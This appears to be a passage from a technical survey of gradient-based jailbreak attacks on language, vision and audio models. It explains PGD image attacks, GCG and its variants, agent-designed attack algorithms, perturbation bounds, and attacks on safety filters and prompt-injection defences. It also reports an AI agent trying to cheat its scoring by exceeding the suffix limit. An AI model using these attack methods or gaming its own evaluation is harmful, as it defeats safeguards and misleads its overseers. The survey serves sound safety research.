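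Carlini and colleagues had a narrower goal, to make a model produce a particular toxic phrase in reply to a harmless conversation. They started from random noise, set ε too high for projection to limit the search in practice, and stopped when the attack succeeded or after 500 steps. It succeeded every time on all four systems they tested: two versions of MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter, which feeds visual information into the language model's inner layers. The attack changed the noise images only slightly, even without an effective limit on the changes.

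The 100% success rate measures whether an image could make the model say a chosen phrase. A reply counted as toxic if it contained that phrase, even if the rest was harmless. Carlini and colleagues also give examples in which an image made a model answer a harmful request it had refused, but they describe one answer as rather poor advice and attribute this to the model's limited ability. Qi and colleagues report lower success rates because they used a harder test, in which one image had to work on many requests and people read the replies.

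### Why pixels are easier to search than words

A gradient describes only what happens when an input changes slightly, and replacing one word with another may change the embedding a great deal.

Suppose an attacker wants to minimize the loss (v − 0.5)², where v is a single number. At v = 0.2, the loss is 0.09 and its derivative is −0.6, so a small increase in v lowers the loss. If v is a pixel's brightness, the attacker can raise it in steps of 0.01 until the loss reaches zero. But if v is a word's embedding, it can take only the values in the vocabulary. If the next value up is 0.95, switching to that word overshoots 0.5 and raises the loss to about 0.20.

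Pixels are also discrete, but the 256 levels that an ordinary image file stores for each colour are so close together that the gradient still predicts well what happens when a pixel moves from one level to the next. A single backward pass also gives a useful direction for changing every pixel value, and PGD changes them all at once. With text, the attacker usually has to run the model on many candidate replacements to find which ones help.

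Images also allow many more possible inputs than text. Qi and colleagues calculate that a 224-by-224-pixel image can take about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ forms, compared with 10¹²⁸ for a 32-word text drawn from a 10,000-word dictionary. Both spaces are too large to search exhaustively, so the larger one helps attackers only because gradients show which changes make a harmful answer more likely.

To compare image and text attacks directly, Qi and colleagues replaced the image with 32 adversarial text tokens, which take up as many positions in MiniGPT-4's input as the image does. They used the same sentences, loss and number of steps, and didn't limit how strange the text could be. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation and ended with a higher loss, even compared with an image attack under a tight perturbation bound. It was also less effective on all four kinds of request in the table above.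 On violence and crime, the model gave fewer harmful answers with the adversarial text than with an ordinary image and no attack.

Qi and colleagues did not generalize from this. They had no theoretical guarantee that images are easier to attack than text, and they noted that better methods for searching text might narrow the gap. Their text attack used an algorithm that predates GCG.

Carlini and colleagues found direct evidence that the text methods of the time were weak. When allowed to change 30 tokens, the better of the two they tested made the safety-trained chatbot Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase at most 8% of the time. To find out whether the model was robust or the search was poor, they built harmless test cases for GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, using brute force to find an input for each case that produced the desired output. The same method found a solution in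 only 11.1% of these cases, so a failed text attack was poor evidence that no successful text existed.

### Models that turn images into tokens

PGD works only if derivatives can be computed from the loss back to the pixels. Early-fusion models such as Chameleon include a rounding step that prevents this.

Rando and colleagues call their smooth substitute for this step a tokeniser shortcut. In the earlier toy codebook, 0.30 and 0.31 both round to 0, but a smooth S-shaped curve centred on 0.5 might turn them into 0.119 and 0.130. The attacker can see from the difference that increasing the input moves the output towards the entry 1. If the attacker raises the input past 0.5, the real tokeniser will switch to that entry too.

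The shortcut is a two-layer network that processes each image vector separately. Rando and colleagues trained two versions on ordinary images to imitate the real tokeniser:

- The embedding shortcut directly outputs the vector that the language model would have received for the chosen token.
- The one-hot shortcut outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the language model receives the average of the tokens' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities.

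The one-hot shortcut brought back the original problem because it matched the tokeniser too closely. It gave nearly all the probability to one token, which left almost no gradient towards the others. Spreading the probabilities more evenly raised the attack's success rate from 12.9% to 71.3%.

With either shortcut, the attack uses ordinary signed gradient descent for 500 steps, without projection because the image may look like anything. With the embedding shortcut, images optimised for the single word "Sure" succeeded on 18.8% of requests, while those optimised for "Sure" followed by a restatement of the request succeeded on 70.0%.

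Rando and colleagues used the embedding shortcut to optimise an image on ten requests, and the image succeeded on 72.5% of unseen requests. Making a separate image for each unseen request did no better, at 70.0%. An image optimised on only one request succeeded on 31.3% of the others, so a handful of varied examples was enough to make an image work on most unseen requests.

These results are for a modified model, in which the shortcut still replaces the tokeniser when the model answers. An attacker who runs Chameleon on their own computer can leave the shortcut in, but a provider's copy would use the real tokeniser. When Rando and colleagues tested single-request images with the real tokeniser, those made with the embedding shortcut did not work, and the success rate of those made with the one-hot shortcut fell from 71.3% to 47.5%.

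GCG, a text attack that used a separate string of 20 tokens for each request, succeeded on 63.8% of requests and needed roughly three times as much computation as the image attack. The images did better than GCG while the shortcut was in place, but the best of them reached only 47.5% on the unmodified model. GCG's 63.8% applies to the unmodified model too, because its text doesn't pass through the image tokeniser. Image attacks on this model therefore needed less computation but were not clearly more effective.

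### Results on newer models

Later VLMs have also proved vulnerable to attackers with white-box access. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025), a report on a competition to attack VLMs, describes an entry that combined an optimised image with a disguised version of the request. The attack succeeded on 91.6% of 350 harmful requests against Qwen-VL and 98.9% against InternVL-2. Much of this success didn't depend on gradients, since disguising the request without any optimisation worked 64.6% of the time. Optimisation alone worked 72.8% of the time.

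Zhang and colleagues tested three more recent models on a benchmark with 13 categories of prohibited request. The table gives average success rates, with GPT-6 as the judge.

| Model | Request alone | Qi and colleagues' method | Jailbreak Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.86% | 22.97% | 84.01% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.04% | 26.17% | 85.77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.18% | 24.93% | 97.95% |

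Some of the gap arises because the two attacks had different tasks. Zhang and colleagues optimised their images for each request and a matching harmful answer, whereas the older method optimises an image on a set of harmful sentences and never uses the request. Zhang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which each method produced one image for 40 unseen requests to Qwen3-VL-8B. Their image succeeded on 34 requests and the older method's on 17, so the newer attack was still clearly stronger, but by a factor of two rather than three or four.

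Success rates also vary widely between categories of request, which the averages don't show. On requests for malware, the newer attack succeeded every time against Gemma-3-12B but only 9.59% of the time against InternVL3.5-8B. An older attack, which uses no gradients and puts text and a related picture in the image, succeeded 42.33% of the time on the same requests against InternVL3.5-8B. White-box access makes high success rates possible on current open models, but it doesn't ensure success on every kind of request.

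### Audio

Sound is also a continuous input, and the same approach works on language models that accept speech. In *GRM*, Wang, Na and colleagues (2026) perturbed the spectrogram, a grid of numbers giving the strength of each frequency band at each moment. They optimised one perturbation per model to make replies begin with an affirmative phrase, then added it to spoken requests not used in the optimisation. Across four open models, the average success rate was 88.46%, compared with 17.79% for unaltered speech. On one of them, Qwen2-Audio, the optimised perturbation reached 92.31%, compared with 21.15% for random noise within the same limits. Perturbing 48 of the 128 frequency bands worked better on that model than perturbing all of them, partly because heavier distortion made the request harder to understand. The perturbations were largely specific to the model they were made for. The experiments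 did not include sound played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

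## How is text perturbed when words are discrete?

A language model looks up each token's embedding in a table, so typed text can supply only the vectors in that table. A gradient step almost always leads to a vector outside it. Suppose "tea" has the embedding (0.20, 0.70) and the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding is (−1, 2). Moving against the gradient with a step size of 0.05 leads to (0.25, 0.60), which matches no token. The nearest token is probably still "tea", so rounding to a real token undoes the step. A step large enough to reach another token can overshoot, as in the earlier one-number example.

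Attackers can perturb text in two ways. They can keep to real tokens and use the gradient only to suggest replacements, as GCG does. Or they can optimise a soft prompt, a list of vectors that takes the place of token embeddings. These vectors can lie between the embeddings of real tokens, so a soft prompt usually matches no real text.

### Soft prompts

To optimise a soft prompt z, the attacker repeats the step

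z ← z − α ∇L(z)

where α is the step size. This is ordinary gradient descent, and the attacker never has to choose between words. The embeddings of a real text are also a list of vectors, so the best soft prompt of a given length has a loss at least as low as the best text of that length.

The drawback is that a chat service accepts text and looks up the embeddings itself, so only someone who runs the model can insert other vectors. VLMs are a partial exception because a user can influence the projector's output, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a sequence of soft tokens, by changing the image.

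Turning a soft prompt back into text can destroy its effect. For example, a vocabulary might have two tokens with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the loss for a vector (a, b) might be (a − 0.5)² + (b − 0.5)². The soft prompt (0.5, 0.5) would have a loss of zero, but each real token would have a loss of 0.5.

### From HotFlip to GCG

Using gradients to choose replacements predates chatbots. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that read news stories character by character. It represented each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for that character and a 0 for every other. If those entries could vary smoothly, the classifier's loss would have a derivative with respect to each one. The estimated effect on the loss of changing character a to character b is the derivative for b minus the derivative for a. One forward pass and one backward pass give this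 estimate for every possible single-character replacement in the text.

HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only wrong labels the classifier gave with at least 90% confidence. Fooling a classifier by changing whole words was harder. Under strict rules to preserve a sentence's meaning, the team found changes of one or two words that fooled a film-review classifier for only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

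Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the estimate in *AutoPrompt* to study what models had learned. They added a few "trigger" tokens to a fill-in-the-blank question and improved them one at a time, using the gradient to shortlist replacements and then running the model on each to find the best. With the resulting triggers, the model RoBERTa classified film reviews as positive or negative with 91% accuracy, without further training.

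*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) describes GBDA, a method closer to soft prompts. It gives every vocabulary token a probability at each position and feeds the model the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. Gradient descent adjusts the probabilities, and random noise with a temperature setting keeps each average fairly close to a single token's embedding. The attacker then samples real tokens from the probabilities. Some samples fail even when the optimisation succeeds, so Guo and colleagues drew several and tested each one.

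*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) returned to real tokens with ARCA, a method that searches for an input and an output together, updating one token at a time. HotFlip and AutoPrompt estimate the effect of a replacement from the gradient at the current token, but this first-order estimate gets worse for replacements farther from that token. ARCA instead averages the gradients at several random tokens, then computes the exact objective for the most promising replacements.

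GCG is a small change to AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt chooses one position and compares replacements only there, whereas GCG compares replacements across all positions at once.

### One iteration of GCG

The attacker starts with a suffix of arbitrary tokens after the request. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The attacker runs the model forward and backward once. This gives a derivative gᵢ(v) of the loss for every position i in the suffix and every token v in the vocabulary.
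2. If xᵢ is the current token at position i, the predicted fall in the loss from replacing it with v is gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(v). The attacker keeps the k tokens with the largest predicted fall at each position.
3. The attacker makes B copies of the suffix. In each copy, a random token from the shortlist replaces the current token at one random position.
4. The model runs on every copy to give its exact loss.
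5. The copy with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

The current suffix doesn't automatically compete with the copies, so the loss can rise from one iteration to the next.

Take the limerick bot from earlier, which nearly always replies "Sorry". The target text is again "Here is one", and the suffix is "tea fish". The vocabulary has five tokens, each with a single number as its embedding: fish −0.6, tea 0, moon 0.5, verse 0.9 and lamp 2. Let the loss be (u + 2v − 1)², where u and v are the embeddings of the first and second suffix tokens. For "tea fish" the loss is 4.84, so the target has a probability of 0.8%.

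The derivative is −4.4 with respect to u and −8.8 with respect to v. Multiplying these by each token's embedding gives the one-hot derivatives. With k = 2, the shortlist at both positions is "lamp" and "verse". Suppose the batch contains each of the four possible replacements once.

| New suffix | Predicted fall in loss | Exact loss | Probability of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp fish | 8.80 | 0.04 | 96% |
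| verse fish | 3.96 | 1.69 | 18% |
| tea lamp | 22.88 | 9.00 | 0.01% |
| tea verse | 13.20 | 0.64 | 53% |

The gradient favours "tea lamp", but that suffix overshoots and nearly doubles the loss. GCG checks the exact loss, so it rejects "tea lamp" and keeps "lamp fish". If AutoPrompt had chosen the second position in advance, it would have ended with "tea verse". Both methods miss "tea moon", which has zero loss, because the gradient-based shortlist excludes "moon".

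To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for several requests, and also the gradients, after limiting the length of each gradient so that no request dominates. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones.

### What the search costs

Zou and colleagues used a 20-token suffix, a shortlist of 256 tokens per position, 512 candidates per iteration and 500 iterations. An attack therefore needs 512 × 500 = 256,000 forward passes to check candidates, plus 500 forward and backward passes to compute gradients. By the usual estimate, a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the gradients account for less than 1% of the total.

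Checking every possible replacement would take far more computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has two million possible single-token replacements. The shortlist cuts these to 5,120, and the batch tests at most a tenth of those.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Before GCG existed, Carlini and colleagues tried two text attacks on Vicuna, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA had a success rate of 8% on Vicuna and 61% on a version of LLaMA without safety training. GBDA's rates were 1% and 10%. Vicuna's safety training seemed to explain the gap between the models, but the brute-force test on GPT-2 suggested that the attacks were also weak.

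To build that test, Carlini and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded how GPT-2 continued. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama", but an opening bracket earlier in the text can make the model close the bracket instead. They used such rare continuations as targets, each with a probability of about one in a million. An attack passed if it found any sequence that produced the target.

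ARCA passed 11.1% of these tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to change, they passed only 30.6% and 9.5%. GPT-2 is also easier to attack than a safety-trained chatbot. A failed search is evidence of a model's robustness only if the same search reliably finds solutions where they are known to exist.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack could make safety-trained models produce harmful output, as image attacks already did. GCG, which Carlini and his co-author Milad Nasr helped develop, confirmed this later that year. The table gives success rates on 100 harmful strings that the model had to reproduce exactly and on 100 harmful requests, with a separate attack for each string and request. PEZ is another method that optimises continuous vectors.

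| Method | Vicuna, exact strings | Vicuna, requests | Llama-2, exact strings | Llama-2, requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 3% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% |

Comparing all positions at once helped most when the model had to produce an exact string, which was the harder task. On requests to Vicuna, AutoPrompt did almost as well with the same affirmative target, so the target probably explains much of the success there. On Llama-2, a universal suffix worked better than a separate suffix for each request. Zou and colleagues optimised one on 25 requests, and it succeeded on 84% of 100 unseen ones, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt.

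### Better objectives

Some improvements to GCG keep its search method but change the loss it minimises. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, found that the first target token was the bottleneck. The ordinary loss treats all target tokens alike, so the search can favour easier tokens over the first. They instead searched for a suffix that made the first token likely, then added the rest of the target. With the same number of iterations, this raised the success rate on unseen requests to Llama-2 from 19.5% to 39.0%.

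Other methods penalise refusals as well as rewarding the target, or drop parts of the target that a harmful answer doesn't need. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) attacks the model's internal representation of refusal, and uses continuous optimisation to reduce computation.

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, based their objective on attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They studied prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions for someone else's model. They attacked models trained with two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, to ignore such instructions.

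In an initial test of whether GCG's gradients helped, a search with randomly chosen candidates reached about the same loss on 50 examples as one guided by gradients, given equal numbers of candidates and iterations. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) similarly reports success rates on Llama-2 of 42% for a simple gradient-free search and 45% for GCG.

ASTRA first searches for tokens that concentrate the model's attention on the planted instruction. Attention is computed by components called heads, and ASTRA gives more weight to the heads whose changes most affect the target's probability. Ordinary GCG then starts from the tokens ASTRA found. In one set of 40 tests with 20 adversarial tokens, GCG succeeded 12.5% of the time and ASTRA 20%. With 25 tokens, the rates were 32.5% and about 57%. Adding five tokens improved GCG's success rate more than switching to ASTRA did at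 20 tokens.

### Better use of the search budget

GCG refines one suffix for hundreds of iterations, although a different early choice might have led to a better result. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) split the same 500 iterations among several searches. They ran ten searches of 30 iterations, chose four of the resulting suffixes, and refined each for 50 more.

Xiao and colleagues also changed how suffixes are chosen, giving extra weight to the requests with the highest losses and favouring suffixes that brought the loss below a threshold for many requests. They did this because the average loss can be low even when the model still refuses some requests. Reducing one request's loss from 0.6 to 0.2 improves the average as much as reducing another's from 4.0 to 3.6, even if the model was already answering the first and still refuses the second.

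Together, these changes raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2 from 43.7% to 78.7% on 200 test requests. The success rate of I-GCG, a variant that can replace several tokens at once, rose from 29.8% to 66.8%. GCG reached 65.2% when it used the new selection rule only to choose the final suffix, so using the rule to decide which searches to continue also helped.

Liu and colleagues measured a baseline success rate of 19.5% for GCG on Llama-2, while Xiao and colleagues measured 43.7%, although both used HarmBench requests and its classifier. Differences in training requests and search settings can evidently matter as much as a new algorithm, so these gains are meaningful only relative to the baseline in the same paper.

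Attacks also differ in where they place the adversarial tokens. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) considers placing them before the request instead of after it, and the SlotGCG method inserts them inside the request.

### Faster and more readable attacks

Nearly all of GCG's computation goes into checking candidates. Probe Sampling reduces this by using a smaller model to help with the search. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) speeds up the gradient step instead, predicting the gradient rather than computing it with a backward pass. The prediction can be inexact because GCG still checks the true loss before replacing a token. This should help most when there are few candidates to check, since the gradient then takes up a larger share of the computation.

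*SALSA* (2026) trains a generator on suffixes already found for three open models, then samples new ones from it. GCG's suffixes look like gibberish and are easy for filters to detect, so *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) searches for readable prompts instead. It guides the search with a diffusion language model, which can revise a whole text rather than write it from left to right, and it doesn't use gradients.

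### Attack algorithms designed by AI agents

AI agents can now improve the algorithms. *Claudini* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 published methods, together with a script that scored new ones under a fixed compute budget. For about 100 rounds, the agent wrote an algorithm, tested it and used the result to design the next one.

Most of this work used random sequences of ten tokens as targets. These contain no refusal to overcome and no familiar phrase to exploit, so they test only how well an algorithm searches. With equal compute, only seven of the 33 methods reached a lower average loss than plain GCG. The best reached 3.23, compared with 4.43 for GCG. Automatically tuning GCG's settings lowered its loss to 3.26, so some of the apparent progress since 2023 may have come from better settings.

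The agent's best algorithms averaged 1.85. One of them, version 82, built on a method that starts with mixtures of tokens and gradually moves towards single ones. GBDA had used the same approach against chatbots with little success. The advantage varied between models, and on Llama-2 version 82 ended with a slightly higher loss than untuned GCG.

Most of the agent's gains came from combining and tuning published ideas. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss in development was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. After running out of improvements in one experiment, it also tried to cheat by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and searching for lucky random seeds. This lowered the loss in development but didn't help on unseen targets.

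### Results on recent models

Plain GCG now fails against some open models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that the same 500-iteration attack succeeded on 41.0% of requests to Mistral-7B, 6.7% of those to Qwen2.5-7B and none of those to Llama-3.1-8B. The Mistral figure depends heavily on the judge, since a second one counted only 16.0%. As with the brute-force test, the zero for Llama doesn't establish that no successful suffix exists. Zhu and colleagues had already made GCG far more effective on the slightly older Llama-3 by using better target openings and a longer suffix.

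Stronger searches have also worked on a reasoning model. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that can filter messages for another model, reasons about whether a message is safe before giving a verdict. In *Claudini*, the target text skipped the reasoning and declared the message safe. On 40 unseen requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the best published method got past the filter 48% of the time, while algorithms from two agent runs did so 75% and 80% of the time. An attacker would still have to get a harmful answer from the model behind the filter.

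The published methods reached losses of 0.01 to 0.03 on the single request used in development, lower than the losses of the agent's algorithms. On the unseen requests, the published methods' losses rose to about 1, while the agent's algorithms stayed below 0.4.

Prompt injection has produced even higher success rates. *Claudini* also tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist planted instructions, with the harmless goal of making it output one chosen word. The best agent-designed algorithms succeeded in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best tuned version of a published method. The agents had developed these algorithms on other models and random targets.

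*Heads of Security* (2026) tested attacks with a more consequential goal, which was to make an assistant call a tool of the attacker's choice. A white-box suffix attack succeeded in 95% of cases on an undefended model, 100% on one trained with SecAlign and 90% on one with the paper's own defence. A case counted as a success if any suffix saved during the search worked, so these rates somewhat overstate how often an attacker who must choose one suffix would succeed.

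## How much do perturbation bounds and iteration counts matter?

A perturbation bound limits how far an attack may change an input, and an iteration count limits how long the attacker searches. Image attacks on a model whose weights the attacker has usually succeed with modest values of both, and raising them further brings small or uneven gains. Text attacks benefit more from extra tokens and computation. Neither a looser bound nor a longer search reliably makes an image attack transfer to other models.

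### Measuring the size of a change

The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a picture with four pixels, changing one pixel by 0.2 makes both norms 0.2. Changing all four by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1, but the L2 norm is still √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2.

In image attacks, ε usually limits the L∞ norm. With ε = 16/255, each colour value may move up or down by at most 16 of its 255 steps, or about 6% of its range. A value of 128 can end anywhere from 112 to 144, which gives 33 possible levels. A 224-by-224-pixel picture has 150,528 such values, so the bound still allows up to about 10²²⁸⁵⁷⁹ different pictures.

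### How step size, steps and ε interact

With PGD steps of 1/255, a pixel value takes 16 steps in the same direction to reach a bound of 16/255, and 64 steps to reach 64/255. A ten-step run would produce the same image under either bound, because no value could move by more than 10/255. Once there have been enough steps to reach the bound, further steps can still move individual values up or down, but they can't make the largest change any larger.

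Nearly all of Qi and colleagues' 5,000 steps were of this second kind, but they still helped. The loss fell slowly until it levelled off at around 5,000 steps. Step sizes above 1/255 worked no better, and sometimes worse.

A model may start giving harmful answers long before the loss converges. Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke every VLM they attacked in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not its language model had received safety training. Optimising one image against eight VLMs at once took about as many steps as optimising it against a single VLM, and reached the same loss.

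### What happens as ε grows

The earlier toxicity figures from Qi and colleagues were for the best of four images per model. The table shows results for all four on the same opening passages.

| Attacked model | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 53.6% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 61.3% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA on Llama-2 | 9.2% | 30.3% | 52.3% | 51.5% | 50.6% |

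On each model, the tightest bound raised toxicity at least about half as much as the most effective setting did. On MiniGPT-4, loosening the bound up to 64/255 kept increasing toxicity, but on InstructBLIP the tightest bound increased it most. Removing the bound never helped, even though this allows every picture that a bound allows, so the search was evidently not finding the most harmful picture. The bounded attacks also started from a photograph of a panda, while the unbounded ones started from random noise.

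When people judged MiniGPT-4's answers to 40 harmful requests, the effect of ε depended on the subject. On disinformation, the share of harmful answers rose steadily with ε, from 58.9% at 16/255 to 74.4% at 32/255, then 84.4%, and finally 91.1% with no bound. The rates for violence and crime (80.0%, 87.3%, 81.3% and 84.0%) and for hostility to humanity (50.0%, 73.3%, 53.3% and 63.3%) were highest at 32/255. The hostility rates are noisy, as they are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that the category had only three requests with ten replies each. But 32/255 also did best on a separate set of 1,000 requests, according to all three automatic raters that Qi and colleagues used.

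Carlini and colleagues set no effective limit on the perturbation and measured how much each image had changed when the attack succeeded. The average L2 distance was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image, 0.86 is about 0.6 of a brightness level per pixel value, and 3.91 is about 2.6 levels. Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the others' average distances were only three to five times LLaVA's. Attacking the MiniGPT-4 version trained with human feedback took about as much distortion as attacking the version trained without it.

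Newer models vary just as much. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tested targeted attacks on four recent VLMs, using randomly paired images so that the desired output had little to do with the original picture. Success generally rose with ε, but the choice of model mattered more. Success passed 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger bounds, while on Phi-3.5-Vision it stayed at around 2% at every bound.

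Gains from a larger perturbation bound can also stop early. *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes an attack that makes answers longer instead of harmful. Raising the bound ε from 2/255 to 8/255 increased the average answer length from 197 to 373 words, but raising it further did not consistently lengthen answers. More iterations tended to produce longer answers, though not at every increase.

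Improving an attack's objective can increase its success more than loosening the perturbation bound. *JaiLIP*, which penalises distance from the original image instead of setting a hard limit, was more successful than PGD with bounds of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 at the same number of iterations.

### Does a looser bound or a longer search help transfer?

These results are for models that the attacker could inspect. Extra optimisation did little to make attacks work on other models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran each attack for 50,000 steps, at least 100 times as many as a jailbreak needed, and the images still failed to jailbreak VLMs outside the attacked group.

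They suggest that an image may offer so many degrees of freedom that an attacker can easily find one that exploits the quirks of a single model. Their 512-by-512 pictures can take roughly 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, compared with about 10¹⁰⁰ for a 20-token suffix. If so, tighter constraints might improve transfer, but ε alone doesn't limit the options much. For a 224-by-224 picture, a bound of 16/255 reduces the number of possible forms from about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ to 10²²⁸⁵⁷⁹, which is still vastly more than any suffix has.

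Qi and colleagues tested each image on the two models it had not been made for. The table shows the share of outputs flagged as toxic.

| Surrogate → target | No attack | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 → InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 57.5% | 55.1% | 56.5% | 50.7% |
| LLaVA → InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 35.5% | 46.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 → LLaVA | 9.2% | 17.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% | 6.5% |
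| InstructBLIP → LLaVA | 9.2% | 20.6% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 6.6% |
| InstructBLIP → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 49.5% | 52.4% | 41.2% |
| LLaVA → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 30.8% | 31.5% |

The tightest bound transferred best in four of the six pairs. This fits the idea that constraints help, but the other two pairs contradict it, and each result depends on a single image. In seven of the 24 cases, the image made the target less toxic than it was with no attack. The paper's summary reports that transfer consistently raised toxicity, but it uses the best of the four images for each pair. An attacker who could not test images on the target would not know which one to choose.

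Evidence from image classifiers is also mixed. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trained ten identical networks from different random starting points and optimised perturbations that worked on many pictures. A larger ε strengthened the attack on the networks used to build it but did not improve transfer to the others. Szegedy and colleagues, however, found that transfer between their digit classifiers rose sharply when they enlarged the perturbations.

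The two experiments probably cover different parts of the same curve relating perturbation size to attack success. Szegedy and colleagues started from the smallest perturbations that would fool the first network, so making them larger could help a lot. Gupta and colleagues tested bounds from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest of these bounds is about 64/255, which may already be past the point where increasing the size helps.

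Attackers can also constrain a perturbation's pattern instead of its size. Cui and colleagues add a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images. They chose the penalty's weight to make the attack succeed more evenly across the models they could not inspect.

### Limits on text

A token can't change by a small percentage as a pixel value can, so text has no close equivalent of the L∞ bound. Researchers instead limit how many tokens an attacker may add or replace, or how unusual the text may be.

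More tokens give an attacker more ways to reach the target. *LARGO* (2025) reports success rates on Llama 2-7B of 13.0% with a 50-token suffix, 19.5% with 100 tokens, 42.0% with 200 and 65.0% with 300. The attack produces readable text, and the longest suffixes were also the most fluent.

Longer suffixes are harder to optimize. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) describes a method that changes suffix tokens at random and keeps the changes that make "Sure" more likely as the first word of the reply. With 1,000 iterations on Gemma-7B, it worked best with a 25-token suffix and worst with a 60-token one. Very long suffixes often led the model to answer an unrelated request, even when the reply began with "Sure".

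Some tokens in a suffix contribute little to the attack. *Mask-GCG* (2025) describes a way to learn which tokens matter, and classifies about 83% of them as high-impact. Removing the least useful ones shortened suffixes by 7.5% on average, which is only one or two tokens in a 20-token suffix, without lowering the success rate.

Attack length may also limit defenders less than it first appears. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) reports that training a model on attacks with 20 or 30 adversarial tokens was enough to make it strongly resistant to longer suffixes.

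### Perplexity as a bound

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, their product is 0.001, and the perplexity is (1/0.001)^(1/3) = 10. A typical GCG suffix has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

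A perplexity limit depends on which model computes it, and an attacker may be able to fool that model too. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) therefore computed perplexity from counts of token pairs in a trillion tokens of text. If "green" appears 1,000 times and "tea" follows it 50 times, the probability of "tea" after "green" is 0.05, apart from a small adjustment that prevents zeros. They computed the perplexity of every run of eight tokens and rejected any text with a run that reached 38,276. This is a loose limit that 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

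Standard GCG suffixes almost never passed. The team then adapted five attacks to stay within the limit. They restricted GCG, for example, to token replacements that kept the text within it. The table shows average success rates on ten models, all with a system prompt telling them to be safe.

| Attack | How it works | No limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Random token changes inside a handwritten template | 89% | 82% |
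| GCG | Token changes guided by gradients | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves readable text placed before the request | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Builds a suffix from tokens a language model finds likely | 10% | 10% |

The limit reduced the success rates of the two token-search attacks only slightly on average, and they still succeeded more often than the attacks designed to be readable. The drop was larger on some models, such as Llama2-7b, where random search fell from 82% to 63% and GCG from 36% to 24%.

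Tightening the limit until it rejected one ordinary text in 20 reduced the success rate of random search to about 25% on Llama2-7b. Even the loose limit rejected 68.7% of harmful requests translated into Finnish and 29.0% of those in German, because the counts it relied on came mainly from English text. Attacks built under tighter limits still transferred at consistently high rates to most of the other models tested.

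### Comparing attacks at equal cost

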